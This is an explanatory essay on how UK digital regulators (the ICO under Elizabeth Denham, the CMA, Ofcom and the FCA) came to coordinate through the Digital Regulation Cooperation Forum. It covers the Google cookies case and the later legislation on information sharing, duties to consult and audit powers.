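# Elizabeth Denham and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's work on algorithms

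## How the forum was founded and what it was for

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary network of UK regulators with responsibilities for online services. Three regulators founded it on 1 July 2020: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law; and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, took part as an observer from the start and became a full member on 1 April 2021. The members use the forum to coordinate their policies, share expertise and run joint projects, including one on the algorithms that online services use.

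Elizabeth Denham led the ICO when the forum began. She had spent a decade as a data protection and information rights regulator in Canada before becoming UK Information Commissioner in 2016, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Elizabeth Denham*. In 2021 she told Parliament that she would not support replacing the separate digital regulators with a single one.

### Three regulators and one service

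In 2020 the ICO's main statutes were the Data Protection Act 2018 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which give people rights over how organisations collect and use information about them. The ICO's *Annual report 2021/22* lists several more, including the Freedom of Information Act and the rules on cookies and marketing calls. The ICO can audit an organisation, take enforcement action against it or prosecute.

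The CMA deals with companies that shut out competitors or treat customers unfairly. On the day the forum launched, the CMA published the final report of a long study of online platforms and digital advertising, and found that competition in those markets was not working well. Ofcom regulated broadcasting and telecommunications, and would also regulate video-sharing platforms established in the UK from 1 November 2020.

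The DRCF's launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, divided online responsibilities among the three regulators. The CMA and Ofcom were responsible for competition, the ICO alone for information rights, and Ofcom alone for media plurality and certain kinds of online content. Only consumer protection was assigned to all three, but in practice their responsibilities overlapped much more because of the way online services make money.

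A free video platform funded by advertising records what each viewer watches, builds a profile from the record, and uses the profile to choose both the next video and the next advertisement. The ICO has to consider whether that use of personal data is lawful and whether viewers can understand it. Ofcom has to consider whether the platform protects children from harmful videos, and the CMA has to consider whether the platform's data keeps new competitors out. All three are looking at the same recommendation system. The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021) describes much the same chain, in which a service with an incentive to capture as much data and attention as possible may spread harmful content, profile its users in ways they cannot see, and weaken potential rivals.

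In September 2021, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked Denham whether an algorithm selecting content for someone is a matter of content or of data. "It is both," she answered, according to the UK Parliament transcript. She explained that the ICO did not regulate content but did regulate the use of data in the systems that deliver it.

Regulators' remits can also conflict. Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from supporting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow a person from one website to the next. This promised more privacy but threatened newspapers and other businesses that use the cookies to sell advertising, and in January 2021 the CMA opened a formal competition investigation. Acting alone, a privacy regulator might have welcomed the change, while a competition regulator would have tried to stop it. *Westminster eForum policy conference* gives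 an insider's view of this kind of tension in 2019 and 2020. In it Jones, a later chief executive of the forum, credits the CMA and the ICO with dispelling the tension through a joint statement, which they issued on 19 May 2021.

### Why the regulators acted in 2020

The regulators already had two-way agreements on sharing information, and since 2018 the ICO and Ofcom had jointly researched what worried people about the internet. Carnegie UK's *Lords Communications and Digital Committee enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2024) describes cooperation among the three as fairly well established before the forum made it formal. Simon McDougall, an executive director who spoke for the ICO at the launch, made the same point in Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well for consumers* (2020). By the summer of 2020, however, more new regulation was on its way, and most of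 it would apply to the same companies.

The largest piece was online safety. The government's Online Harms White Paper had proposed making companies responsible for keeping their users safe, and in February 2020 ministers announced that they were inclined to have Ofcom enforce this (UK government, *Government minded to appoint Ofcom as online harms regulator*). The proposal became the draft Online Safety Bill of 2021, which would require social media platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal and harmful content, under Ofcom's supervision.

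Meanwhile the ICO had its own measure, the Age Appropriate Design Code (or Children's Code), before Parliament. This statutory code sets 15 standards for how online services that children are likely to use should handle their personal data. It came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had twelve months to comply. A video platform popular with teenagers would therefore soon answer to both the ICO, under the code, and Ofcom, under the video-sharing rules, for protecting the same children.

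In March 2020 the government had asked the CMA to lead a Digital Markets Taskforce, with staff from the ICO and Ofcom, to advise on new rules for powerful digital platforms. The forum was a separate, standing arrangement, but the regulators expected it to work closely with the taskforce. They also cited the approaching end of the EU transition, the period after Brexit in which EU law continued to apply in the UK. They did not explain the connection, but the UK would be setting more of its own digital rules afterwards.

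The evidence for one further explanation is weaker. CMS Law-Now's *UK regulators outline roadmap for cooperation* (2021), a law firm's commentary, traces the forum to recommendations in the CMA's study of platforms and advertising. At the launch, the regulators listed the study only as one of several recent developments, not as a reason for creating the forum.

### Denham's part in the founding

Three bodies created the forum together, and the public record does not single out Denham or anyone else as its founder. She did not speak at the launch, but this is weak evidence about her role, since the CMA and Ofcom also had senior officials make the announcement rather than their chief executives.

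According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Sense Or Censorship* (July 2019), Denham responded to the Online Harms White Paper by floating the idea of bringing existing regulators together under a single committee to coordinate the regulation of online harms. This suggests she had something like the forum in mind a year before it existed. However, her committee would have had a narrower subject, and nothing published at the forum's launch connects the two.

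In a December 2020 statement carried by WiredGov's *Competition and Markets Authority advises government on new regulatory regime* (2020), Denham described the ICO as continuing to work through the forum with the CMA, Ofcom and the FCA. In her evidence of September 2021, she called it "a collaboration between Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the CMA" and claimed no credit for the idea. She headed one of the forum's founding members, and any larger role in its founding is conjecture.

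### Six objectives and no powers

The founders gave the forum six objectives. In plain words, they were to:

1. talk and work together, so that rules and enforcement fit with each other across policy areas;
2. use their combined expertise to study new problems and shape policy on them;
3. pool knowledge and resources, so that each regulator has the skills and tools it needs;
4. spot digital trends early and reach a common understanding of them;
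5. promote innovation by exchanging experience, including experience of new ways to regulate;
6. exchange information and good practice with regulators abroad.

All six of the forum's objectives concern how regulators work with one another. None sets a target for what should happen to platforms or their users, so a reader cannot judge from them alone whether the forum has made online services safer, fairer or more private.

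The founders made explicit that the forum was a non-statutory body, meaning that no Act of Parliament created it or gave it powers. It made no decisions and gave its members no formal advice or directions. Each regulator kept its own statutory duties and answered for its own decisions. If the CMA and the ICO had been unable to resolve a disagreement about Google's cookies, they could have argued it out at the forum, but the forum could not have settled it.

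The regulators could still share information only where the law allowed, and membership did not entitle them to see each other's files. Their memoranda of understanding (published agreements on how they would share information) were each between two regulators. By March 2021 they had noticed that these agreements fitted poorly with projects involving three or four members. They were already discussing whether cooperation needed support in law with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was responsible for digital policy. The forum also planned to invite one of the department's directors general to some meetings.

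### The workplan for 2021-22

The forum published its first annual plan on 10 March 2021. The plan listed projects, most of which included a workshop or a publication, whereas the launch document had set out aims. The regulators grouped the projects under three priorities.

The forum's first priority was to respond to changes in technology and industry through four joint projects. As far as possible, each project was to have a single team, approach outside parties only once, and publish its findings jointly.

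- The project on design frameworks dealt with rules that require companies to build protections into a service from the beginning. Data protection law already demanded "data protection by design", the government was preparing a voluntary framework for safety by design, and the CMA wanted companies to present choices fairly. The regulators planned to work out how a company could satisfy all of these at once.
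- A second project covered algorithmic processing, the automated handling of data by computer systems.
- Work on digital advertising technologies was to bring in the Advertising Standards Authority where appropriate, and to examine how advertising-funded businesses affect competition, consumers and privacy together.
- The last project concerned end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the receiver read a message. It protects privacy, but it also makes services harder to oversee and may make it harder for users to switch between them.

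Some projects were more developed than others. The regulators promised a workshop on encryption and a summary of its outcomes, and CMS Law-Now judged that part of the plan relatively underdeveloped.

The second priority was to address areas where existing or planned rules overlapped. The CMA and the ICO would work on competition and data protection, including Google's changes to Chrome. The ICO and Ofcom would work on the Children's Code, video-sharing platforms and online safety, and would consider whether companies needed joint guidance. The third priority was skills. Every member needed staff who understood data science and AI, but they were hard to recruit, so the regulators proposed to consider secondments, shared offices, joint recruitment and a common centre of expertise. They also promised to set up a dedicated secretariat and to report on progress after twelve months.

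The plan confirmed the FCA's promotion from observer to full member. The regulators said this was because financial business was moving online. The FCA added financial services to the forum's range and brought new expertise, but its responsibilities for competition and consumer protection also created new overlaps between members.

In the DRCF's press release, *A joined-up approach to digital regulation*, Denham commented on the plan alongside the chief executives of Ofcom and the CMA. "Practical cooperation between regulators will drive better outcomes for business and individuals," she said. She stressed innovation and economic development as well as protection, in line with the forum's objectives.

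### New leadership at the end of 2021

The forum had no chief executive for its first sixteen months. On 1 November 2021 the members announced the appointment of Gill Whitehead, a former Google, Channel 4 and BBC executive, who started on 15 November. Ofcom's *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum* (2021) names Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, as the forum's chair at the time. Whitehead took charge of the secretariat and delivering the workplan, but had no authority over the regulators.

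Denham left office two weeks after Whitehead arrived. Her five-year term should have ended in July 2021, but she agreed to stay until 31 October while the government looked for a successor, as Research Live's *Denham's information commissioner term extended* (2021) reported. In September, the chair of the parliamentary committee still expected her to leave at the end of October, but she then accepted a second extension. Her term ended on 30 November 2021, according to the UK government's *John Edwards is confirmed as the new Information Commissioner* (2021).

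The office had no commissioner for the following month. Deputy commissioners carried out its regulatory duties, and Paul Arnold, the deputy chief executive, took over as accounting officer. John Edwards, previously New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, began a five-year term on 3 January 2022 and started work the next day. In the ICO's annual report that July, he wrote that the forum was still in its infancy but already having a practical impact.

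## Denham's case for separate regulators acting together

Denham made her fullest case for joint regulation in September 2021, two months before she left office. On 16 September she sent Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill a short submission, the ICO's *The Information Commissioner's response to the Draft Online Safety Bill*. A week later she answered the committee's questions alongside Stephen Bonner, an ICO executive director. The transcript is in the committee's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). She wanted the UK to keep its separate regulators, give them broadly equal powers and have them act together in dealing with large platforms. She also wanted the ICO alone to decide questions of privacy, which is harder to reconcile with her other proposals.

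### How she came to reject a single regulator

Three years earlier, in September 2018, Denham had no firm view on how many regulators there should be. A member of a House of Lords committee asked her whether the many bodies regulating parts of the internet needed a co-ordinating body, or a "meta-regulator" above them. According to the Select Committee on Communications' *The internet* (2018), she said the number of regulators was a matter for Parliament. She advised Parliament to list the online harms and check which of them existing regulators already covered before creating a new regulator.

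Denham liked the idea of a co-ordinating body. The one she described would look ahead for new risks and gaps in the law, help regulators obtain resources, and bring in people who understood changing social attitudes. It differed somewhat from the DRCF, which consists of the regulators themselves.

By January 2021, six months after the forum was formed, Denham was arguing for joint action as one of its participants. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021) records her comparing the remits of the ICO and Ofcom to the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. She supported the government's choice of Ofcom to regulate online harms. When the chair asked whether competition law could make social media companies behave better, she answered that it would take competition law, content regulation and data protection together. She said the three regulators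 had an opportunity to "choreograph our response to big tech".

In September 2021 Denham said that she would not support a single regulator "for all the reasons you have just stated". She was agreeing with the committee's chair, Damian Collins, who had remarked that the internet was no longer a discrete thing but "almost everything", so one regulator would struggle to cover it. She added only that the existing regulators had distinct objectives, which sometimes overlapped.

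In her 2018 evidence, Denham said that data protection law applies to "the greengrocer or Google", online and offline. A single internet regulator would therefore have to regulate how the greengrocer handles customer records as well, or leave that to the ICO. If it left that to the ICO, the country would still have two data protection regulators and a boundary between them to manage.

There is also a reasonable case for a single regulator. It could weigh privacy, safety and competition within one organisation and give companies one answer. It would also give the public one place to complain, and Denham had agreed in 2018 that people did not know where to take complaints about online videos. She did not go through these advantages in her evidence, but her position depends on cooperation providing most of them.

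### Content selected for a child

Denham replied that algorithmic selection is a matter of both content and data, and she raised the case of children to explain this. Suppose a thirteen-year-old watches a few videos about dieting. The platform records what she watches, infers that she wants to lose weight, and fills her feed with similar videos.

The ICO would first examine how the platform used the girl's data. Under the Children's Code, a platform should normally leave profiling off for a child and collect only the data it needs for the parts of the service she is actively using. The ICO would also examine the inference that the girl wanted to lose weight. She never told the platform this, but Denham told the committee that inferred data is personal data, so data protection law still applies. The ICO would then consider whether the girl can find out what the platform has concluded about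 her. Denham regarded "Why am I seeing this?" as very much a data protection question.

A platform that profiled the same girl to recommend football videos would have to answer the same questions, because they don't depend on what the videos show.

Under the draft Bill, Ofcom would start with the risk of harm, asking whether the videos could hurt a child, whether the platform had assessed that risk, and what it had done to reduce it. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who gave evidence to the committee on the same day as Denham, said that material that is harmless in single items can become harmful when algorithms gather it and target it at vulnerable people. A child might be unharmed by one dieting video but harmed by fifty in a row. To find that kind of harm, Ofcom would have to study the same recommendation system as the ICO, rather than just looking at videos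 one at a time.

Sometimes one change would satisfy both regulators. If the platform switched off profiling, it would stop using the girl's viewing history and would probably also stop sending her a stream of dieting videos. In other cases their demands could conflict. A platform cannot give children special protection unless it has some idea which users are children, and finding out may mean collecting more data about everyone. Denham acknowledged this in January 2021, when she said content regulation would require companies and the regulator to know more about users. Without coordination, Ofcom might press a platform to gather information that the ICO would tell it to delete.

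Denham had divided the work in much the same way in 2018, when a peer asked her about disturbing YouTube videos aimed at young children. She said that complaints about a video's content would not come to the ICO, but that the use of personal data to target advertising at the viewer would be her responsibility.

The division also leaves out issues that fall outside all the regulators' remits, and cooperation between them does not close that gap. In January 2021 an MP asked who was responsible when recommendation systems drew people into ever narrower material and divided society. Denham replied that the ICO could examine an algorithm's effect on an individual, but that there was a gap for its effect on society as a whole.

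### Who decides about privacy

The draft Bill required platforms to have regard to users' privacy when they designed safety measures. Ofcom would supervise those measures, but the ICO already enforced data protection law and the separate rules on cookies and electronic marketing. Denham said in her written evidence that existing law would ultimately address every substantive privacy problem her office could identify under the new regime. She feared that companies would face a "patchwork" of privacy requirements, and that the two regulators would duplicate work and reach inconsistent decisions.

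Her main example was the super-complaint, which would let an organisation such as a charity raise a problem on behalf of many users. The draft Bill did not make clear whether Ofcom or the ICO should decide a super-complaint alleging that a platform had invaded people's privacy. Denham asked for a "bright line" in the legislation giving such decisions to the ICO.

This fits awkwardly with what she had told MPs in January, when she said that competition, content and privacy regulators needed to take down some of the walls between them, and that they were not so worried about "defending our perimeters". Eight months later she wanted Parliament to set one of those perimeters in law. The most likely explanation is that she now had a Bill to read. In January she had declined to judge the online harms framework because the government had not yet published the detail. But the proposal also protected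 the authority of the office she led.

Denham's answer to the tension was for the regulators to work together but for one of them to make the final decision. She wrote in her evidence that the ICO would lead on online privacy "in collaboration with Ofcom where relevant". The two could investigate a platform jointly and share their findings, and the platform would still know whose ruling on privacy counted. She told the committee that the regulators already cooperated well and that she was asking for clarity in the law.

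That works well enough for a super-complaint that is only about privacy, but less well for a system that checks users' ages. The ICO can decide whether the system collects too much data, and Ofcom can decide whether it keeps enough children away from harmful material, but somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much safety. Denham called such trade-offs "inevitable". If the ICO found the checks unlawful, Ofcom would have to look for another measure, even if the checks were effective. When Collins asked Denham where she would draw the line for algorithmic selection, she answered "It is both", which acknowledged the overlap but didn't explain where the line should go.

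### Equal powers and compulsory audits

Denham's strongest argument for joint action was that it would prevent forum shopping, in which a company exploits differences between regulators to get the most favourable treatment. She told the committee that platforms were "the size of nation states" and could set one regulator against another. A company might tell the competition regulator that it had to cut off rivals' access to data to protect privacy, then tell the privacy regulator that stricter rules would damage competition. Such claims are easier to sustain if the regulators don't share information. Denham said they needed new legal duties and information-sharing powers to prevent this.

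Denham also wanted the regulators' powers to be broadly equivalent, though not identical. The draft Bill would allow fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover, compared with 4% under data protection law. She worried that a company would follow the content rules and treat data protection as less important.

Her experience at the ICO gives this some support. Before 2018 it could fine at most £500,000. She told MPs in January 2021 that the much larger fines since then had got boardrooms' attention, and that investment in data security was higher than ever, partly from fear of sanctions. But she also said in 2018 that damage to a big company's reputation might worry it more than the fine, and in September 2021 that regulators could not "fine our way out" of online harms. The difference between 4% and 10% probably matters less than the increase from £500,000 to 4% did.

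Denham thought Ofcom would have weaker audit powers than the ICO. Collins pointed out that social media companies largely reported on themselves. He said anyone can see a harmful post, but the failure in the system that spread it is much harder to see. Denham agreed. The Bill would let Ofcom demand information and transparency reports, but she wanted Ofcom to have compulsory audit powers too, so that it could "look under the bonnet". An audit would let Ofcom's staff check a company's account of its own system, rather than rely on it as they would with an information request. The ICO could already carry out compulsory audits and was using them to examine some of the riskiest uses of children's data. Bonner added that regulators should also look at outcomes, because transparency might not be enough.

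Denham thought the Bill gave Ofcom no power over companies based abroad, but said she might be wrong. Collins replied that other witnesses had described Ofcom's powers as wide-ranging, including abroad, and asked for a detailed comparison. Denham promised to send one in writing.

### The test of Google's cookies

Denham's example of forum shopping was a company that claimed to be changing third-party advertising "in the privacy interest". She did not name Google, but the description closely fits the Privacy Sandbox, Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and replace them with its own advertising tools. It was the forum members' most prominent joint case and ran for more than four years, mostly after Denham had left.

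Ending this tracking across websites offered a real privacy gain. In its earlier work on advertising auctions, the ICO had found that companies built extremely detailed profiles of people and shared them repeatedly, often without those people knowing. The ICO (2024) said it had regarded blocking these cookies as a positive step for consumers since the project began in 2019.

Removing the cookies also clearly threatened competition. Google could still learn about people from its own search engine, video site and other services, while rival publishers had much less data of their own. The CMA had analysed a Google trial in which some publishers could not use the cookies for personalised advertising while their competitors could, and found that the revenue of those without them fell by around 70% in the short run. The trial showed how much money depended on the cookies, though it did not test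 what would happen if every publisher lost them at once.

*Competition and data protection in digital markets* (2021), which Denham signed with Andrea Coscelli, the CMA's chief executive, sets out how the ICO and CMA would handle such conflicts. The two regulators rejected the idea that competition and data protection are opposed. Stronger competition can improve privacy, because a platform with no serious rivals can offer people "take it or leave it" terms for their data. Some remedies also serve both aims. If a regulator stops a dominant platform from combining data from its different services, the platform loses an advantage over its rivals and its users face less profiling.

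The CMA and the ICO admitted two possible tensions between competition and data protection. A competition regulator might want to make a large platform share data with smaller firms, which would put personal data into more hands. In the second, which was closer to the Google case, a large company might read data protection law as allowing it to pass data freely among its own businesses while forbidding the same transfer to an independent firm. The regulators said that neither area of law supports such a rule of thumb, and that they would assess each case on its facts. They did not say whether competition or data protection should take priority when a measure really does help one and harm the other.

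In the press release (ICO and CMA, 2021), Coscelli warned firms not to use data protection "as an excuse for anticompetitive behaviour", while Denham spoke about responsible data sharing and public trust. The regulators also updated their 2015 memorandum of understanding. Computer Weekly's *UK regulators commit to closer cooperation on digital economy* notes that the memorandum did not oblige either regulator to disclose information if this would breach its statutory responsibilities.

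Denham returned to the subject five days before her term ended, with the ICO's *Data protection and privacy expectations for online advertising proposals* (2021). This formal opinion set out the data protection standards that Google and other developers would be expected to meet in their replacements for cookies. According to the ICO, Denham said when announcing it that companies were sharing details of people's online activity with "hundreds, if not thousands" of other companies.

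On 11 February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google instead of ruling on whether the company had broken competition law. Google agreed not to remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied, and to observe a standstill of at least 60 days before removing them. It also agreed to limit its use of data across its own services, not to favour its own advertising business, and to involve both regulators in developing and testing the new tools. A trustee would work with the CMA to monitor compliance, and the commitments would last six years unless the CMA released Google earlier. The ICO (2022) welcomed the commitments, saying that consumers benefit when companies consider privacy and competition together.

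So far the case supports Denham. Google had offered a privacy reason for a change that could have strengthened its hold on advertising, and the regulators dealt with the privacy and competition issues together. But the commitments only controlled how Google could remove the cookies and did not require it to do so.

In July 2024 Google dropped the plan and said that it would ask Chrome users to choose whether to keep the cookies. The ICO said it was disappointed. The CMA (2024) found that Google had complied with its commitments throughout the six-month period that included the announcement. The ICO had also been concerned that one of Google's replacement tools did not tell people clearly enough how it used their data, and that another might have flaws that would let someone identify anonymous users, as reported in AdExchanger's *What does Google's plan to keep cookies mean for its relationship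 with regulators*.

Google also abandoned the choice screen in April 2025, leaving people to block the cookies through Chrome's existing settings. It then asked the CMA to end the commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation objected, several because Google might change its mind again once it was free of them. The CMA (2025) still released Google on 17 October 2025, reasoning that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies. It said it could open a new investigation if Google revived the plan. Google announced the same day that it was retiring several of the replacement tools. Publishers kept the cookies they depended on, so the ICO did not get the change it had wanted since 2019.

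## Should cooperation be required by law?

The CMA and the ICO worked together on Google's cookies though no law required them to. In November 2020, shortly before that case began, the government had asked the forum's three founders whether digital regulators needed further measures to help them cooperate. Three answers emerged over the next two years. The regulators wanted to keep the forum voluntary but change some of the law around it. A House of Lords committee wanted Parliament to turn the forum into a body that could direct its members. Ministers preferred to leave the forum as it was and put a few narrower duties into new legislation.

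### What the regulators asked for

On 4 May 2021, the DRCF published a submission to DCMS from its founders, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom. The FCA had joined by then, but the views were the founders' alone. They said that working together under existing law was the fastest way to get results, but that a voluntary approach might have limits in the long term. Their most concrete request was about information.

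Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 generally stops public authorities from disclosing what they learn about a business or a person through their competition and consumer work. Under exceptions known as information gateways, an authority can disclose information if the business consents or if disclosure helps the authority do its own job. It can also pass information to another body to help with that body's work, but only for work under laws that the Act lists. The list included the Communications Act 2003, which Ofcom enforces. The DRCF pointed out that the list did not include the UK GDPR or the Data Protection Act 2018.

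Suppose the CMA investigated an advertising company and obtained documents showing how the company profiled people. The CMA could use the third gateway to send the documents to Ofcom if they would help with Ofcom's work under the Communications Act, but could not use it to send them to the ICO if they suggested a breach of data protection law. The ICO might still receive them, because the Data Protection Act says that in most circumstances other laws do not prevent people from giving the ICO information it needs. The regulators called the position inconsistent and wanted to remove the uncertainty and legal risk.

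The regulators also complained more broadly that the gateways generally let one regulator use information for its own work or send it to another for that regulator's work, but did not provide for joint projects. Their memoranda of understanding could not fix this because they did not change the law. The regulators suggested, as a minimum, a new gateway in the Enterprise Act for cooperation on digital matters. They wanted to keep controls on confidential information so that companies could trust them with it.

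The submission also offered the government three kinds of legal duty to consider:

- Aligned supplementary duties would give the regulators a common aim alongside their existing ones, such as promoting the interests of consumers and citizens. At the time the CMA's duties referred to consumers, Ofcom's to consumers and citizens, and the ICO's to the people whose data organisations hold.
- A duty to consult would make a regulator seek the views of another with relevant expertise and take account of them. If the CMA wanted a platform to share data with rivals, for example, it would ask the ICO about the effect on privacy.
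- A duty to cooperate would go beyond formal consultation and cover informal advice and the sharing of information.

The regulators had a model for the last of these in financial services law. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, must consult each other before acting in a way that could seriously harm the other's objectives. The duty does not apply where it would conflict with a regulator's own objectives or where the burden would outweigh the benefit. Such a duty can make regulators talk before they act, but it doesn't determine which of them should give way. The submission proposed that each regulator should continue to act for its own primary purpose and explain publicly how it had weighed wider concerns.

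The regulators opposed a new digital body, arguing that it would need specialists they already employed, might lose sight of the links between digital services and traditional ones, and would add another layer of decisions in a fast-moving industry. These are sensible practical objections, though they came from organisations that such a body might have overseen. Two years earlier an Ofcom director had seen "real attractions" in an overarching body, according to UK Parliament's *Regulating in a digital world*.

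### The Lords' proposal for a board

A 2019 report by the House of Lords communications committee proposed a Digital Authority to coordinate the regulators. The committee cited Denham's suggestion of a body that would look ahead for new trends, but its proposed Authority was much stronger. It could instruct regulators to deal with particular problems, and would advise ministers and Parliament where no regulator had the necessary powers. An independent chair would lead a board of independent members and the regulators' chief executives. The Authority would report to a Cabinet Office minister and, every quarter, to Parliament.

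The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee returned to the subject after the regulators had set up the forum. *Digital regulation*, which the committee published on 13 December 2021, called the forum "a small step in the right direction". It recommended that Parliament put the forum on a statutory footing, rename it the Digital Regulation Board and let it resolve conflicts by directing its members. An independent chair would answer to Parliament, and the regulators would have duties to consult and cooperate. The committee did not want to merge the regulators because it thought a single regulator could become unmanageable.

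Witnesses warned that a voluntary forum could disappear at short notice. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, pointed out that the forum was working on children's rights without a seat for the Children's Commissioner, who has a statutory duty to represent children in England. The forum's members replied that expanding too quickly would make it harder to get work done.

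The best argument for the board was that cooperation may not settle a real disagreement. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects privacy but can hide child abuse. One regulator might want a platform to strengthen its encryption while another wanted it to use less. Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of technology and innovation, confirmed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) that the forum's members could not overrule one another.

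At the same hearing Lord Foster, a committee member, said he could not see how regulators would each remain separately accountable for joint guidance if they had all compromised to produce it. Almond answered that regulators could do a lot voluntarily but would eventually need a better legal framework. A board with an accountable chair would at least give Parliament someone to question about the compromise.

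However, the committee did not say how broad the board's power to direct regulators should be. If data protection law plainly forbade a way of checking users' ages, the board could hardly order the ICO to allow it unless Parliament also changed that law. The power would be more useful where both regulators had discretion, for example over which of several lawful checks a platform should use. Even then, the board would be making a choice about privacy that the law had given to the ICO.

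### Why the government refused

The government rejected the proposed board on 28 March 2022. According to the House of Lords Library's summary of its reply, the government argued that a body with powers over regulators would blur their independence and accountability. It also said that the government and Parliament should deal with trade-offs between regulators rather than delegate them to a coordinating body.

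Lord Parkinson, a DCMS minister, defended this decision in a debate on 21 July 2022 (Hansard, *Digital Regulation*, 2022). He said that the regulators' responsibilities were already changing, and that a new statutory body would make it harder for companies and consumers to see who was responsible for what. He also thought that a voluntary forum could move faster. Chris Philp, then the minister for the digital economy, had told the Lords committee that the regulators set up the forum much more quickly than a statutory body could have been created. Parkinson added that the Netherlands and Australia had established comparable bodies.

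Speed is a good reason to start with a voluntary forum, but a weaker reason to keep it voluntary. The accountability argument is stronger. If the board overruled the ICO, people affected by the decision might not know which of them to blame, and a court might have to work out which had made it.

The government's view that ministers and Parliament should settle trade-offs is only partly convincing. Parliament can require platforms to protect both children and privacy, but regulators will have to make many of the choices it cannot settle in advance, such as how much data each new age check may collect. According to Hansard, Lord Vaizey, a member of the committee, said in the same debate that it was important for someone to resolve conflicts between regulators, and noted that the forum had a chief executive but no board.

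Ministers could try to influence the forum without a statute, though its members remained independent. In March 2022, Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State, sent the members the government's priorities while they were preparing their next workplan. In *Letter from DCMS Secretary of State to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, Dorries (2022) asked for regulation that was "unashamedly pro growth" and for news of how the forum would work with other regulators. She also passed on requests for more clarity about how its members reached collective decisions.

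### A different answer from the ICO

In September 2021 Denham told Parliament that the regulators needed both information-sharing powers and "duties to respect the other regulatory objectives". She said all the digital regulators had asked DCMS for these. That November, Almond told the Lords that voluntary work was faster than waiting for a new authority, but that achieving its full potential would also require "a degree of legislative reform". He said the limits on sharing information had made the regulators "tread very carefully" in the Google case.

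On 26 May 2022 Almond gave evidence to MPs examining the Online Safety Bill. Maria Miller, a Conservative MP, asked whether the Bill should include a duty to cooperate with Ofcom or other regulators in case relations became more tense. According to Hansard's *Committee stage & Committee Debate* (2022), Almond said there was no case for further cooperation duties because the Bill already required Ofcom to consult the ICO on codes and guidance that affected privacy. He then told Philp that a common interest had brought the forum's members together and that they did not need statutory duties to cooperate.

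Almond's reply to Miller is fairly easy to reconcile with Denham's request. Denham had been commenting on a draft, and by May 2022 the government had added the ICO to the Bill in several places as a body that Ofcom must consult. Almond was also talking mainly about the ICO and Ofcom, and did not say that the regulators no longer needed better gateways.

Almond's reply to Philp is harder to reconcile with Denham's position, because he now said that all four members of the forum could do without the kind of duties she had asked for. By then the ICO had a new commissioner and the government had rejected the Lords' board, but Almond gave neither as a reason. Goodwill was also a poor answer to Miller, who had asked what would happen if there were less of it.

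Carnegie UK Trust's *Working with other regulators* criticised the Bill for leaving out a general requirement to cooperate. It gave the example of fraudulent advertising, where Ofcom would enforce a new duty on platforms but would need to work with the FCA. The consultation with the ICO that Almond described would not help Ofcom work with the FCA.

### What Parliament has since provided

The regulators got part of what they wanted on gateways. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added the UK GDPR and the rules on cookies and electronic marketing to the Enterprise Act's list of permitted purposes. The CMA can therefore help the ICO enforce those rules through the same kind of gateway it already used to help Ofcom. This fixes the inconsistency the regulators identified in 2021. But a disclosure must still help a particular body carry out a particular function, and the regulators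 had also wanted a gateway for joint work.

Parliament chose to impose specific duties to consult. The 2024 Act gave the CMA new powers over the largest digital companies, and since 1 January 2025 the CMA has had to consult other regulators about some uses of them. It must consult Ofcom or the FCA where their competition powers may overlap with its own. It must consult the ICO if a proposal is likely to have "a material adverse effect" on the ICO's ability to carry out its work. Similar rules require it to consult the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority.

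The CMA's duty to consult the ICO is narrow. If the CMA proposed making a search engine share records of people's searches with its rivals, for example, it would have to consult the ICO only if it decided that the proposal would get in the way of the ICO's work. That is not quite the same as deciding whether the proposal would reduce people's privacy. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can also limit or skip consultation if it considers that the burden outweighs the benefits.

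The regulators have added some detail by agreement. A memorandum between the CMA and ICO commits them to being open with each other, within the legal limits on sharing information. The CMA's memorandum with the FCA notes that the FCA can also make recommendations to the CMA under the Act, so it does not always have to wait to be consulted.

Two other Acts contain separate duties. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom to consult the ICO when preparing its codes of practice. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ICO must, when it considers this appropriate, consult other regulators about how its data protection work may affect growth, innovation and competition. It must also have regard to innovation and competition in that work, which brings its aims somewhat closer to the CMA's. None of the three Acts creates a general duty to cooperate or gives the forum a statutory basis.

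Denham got most of what she wanted on audits. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can send a company an audit notice to check whether it is complying, or to assess the risk that it won't and how to reduce that risk. The notice can require the company to let Ofcom's staff enter and inspect its premises. It is an offence to intentionally obstruct them or, without a reasonable excuse, to fail to meet their requirements. These powers came into force on 10 January 2024.

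In its consultation on illegal content, Ofcom said it expected to send formal requests for information regularly from the start, and to use its audit and inspection powers less often. This is understandable, because an audit takes more work for both sides. But it also means that Ofcom will less often do what Denham had wanted and look inside a system for itself.

Parliament did not draw the "bright line" on privacy that Denham had asked for. Super-complaints under the Online Safety Act, including those about privacy, go to Ofcom rather than the ICO. The ICO still enforces data protection law, so a platform cannot use its safety duties to excuse breaking it. Almond told MPs that the Bill struck an appropriate balance and that companies had to deliver both privacy and safety. This makes the companies' obligations clear but gives them less help when the two regulators disagree about a particular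 age check.

### Whether AI needs its own law

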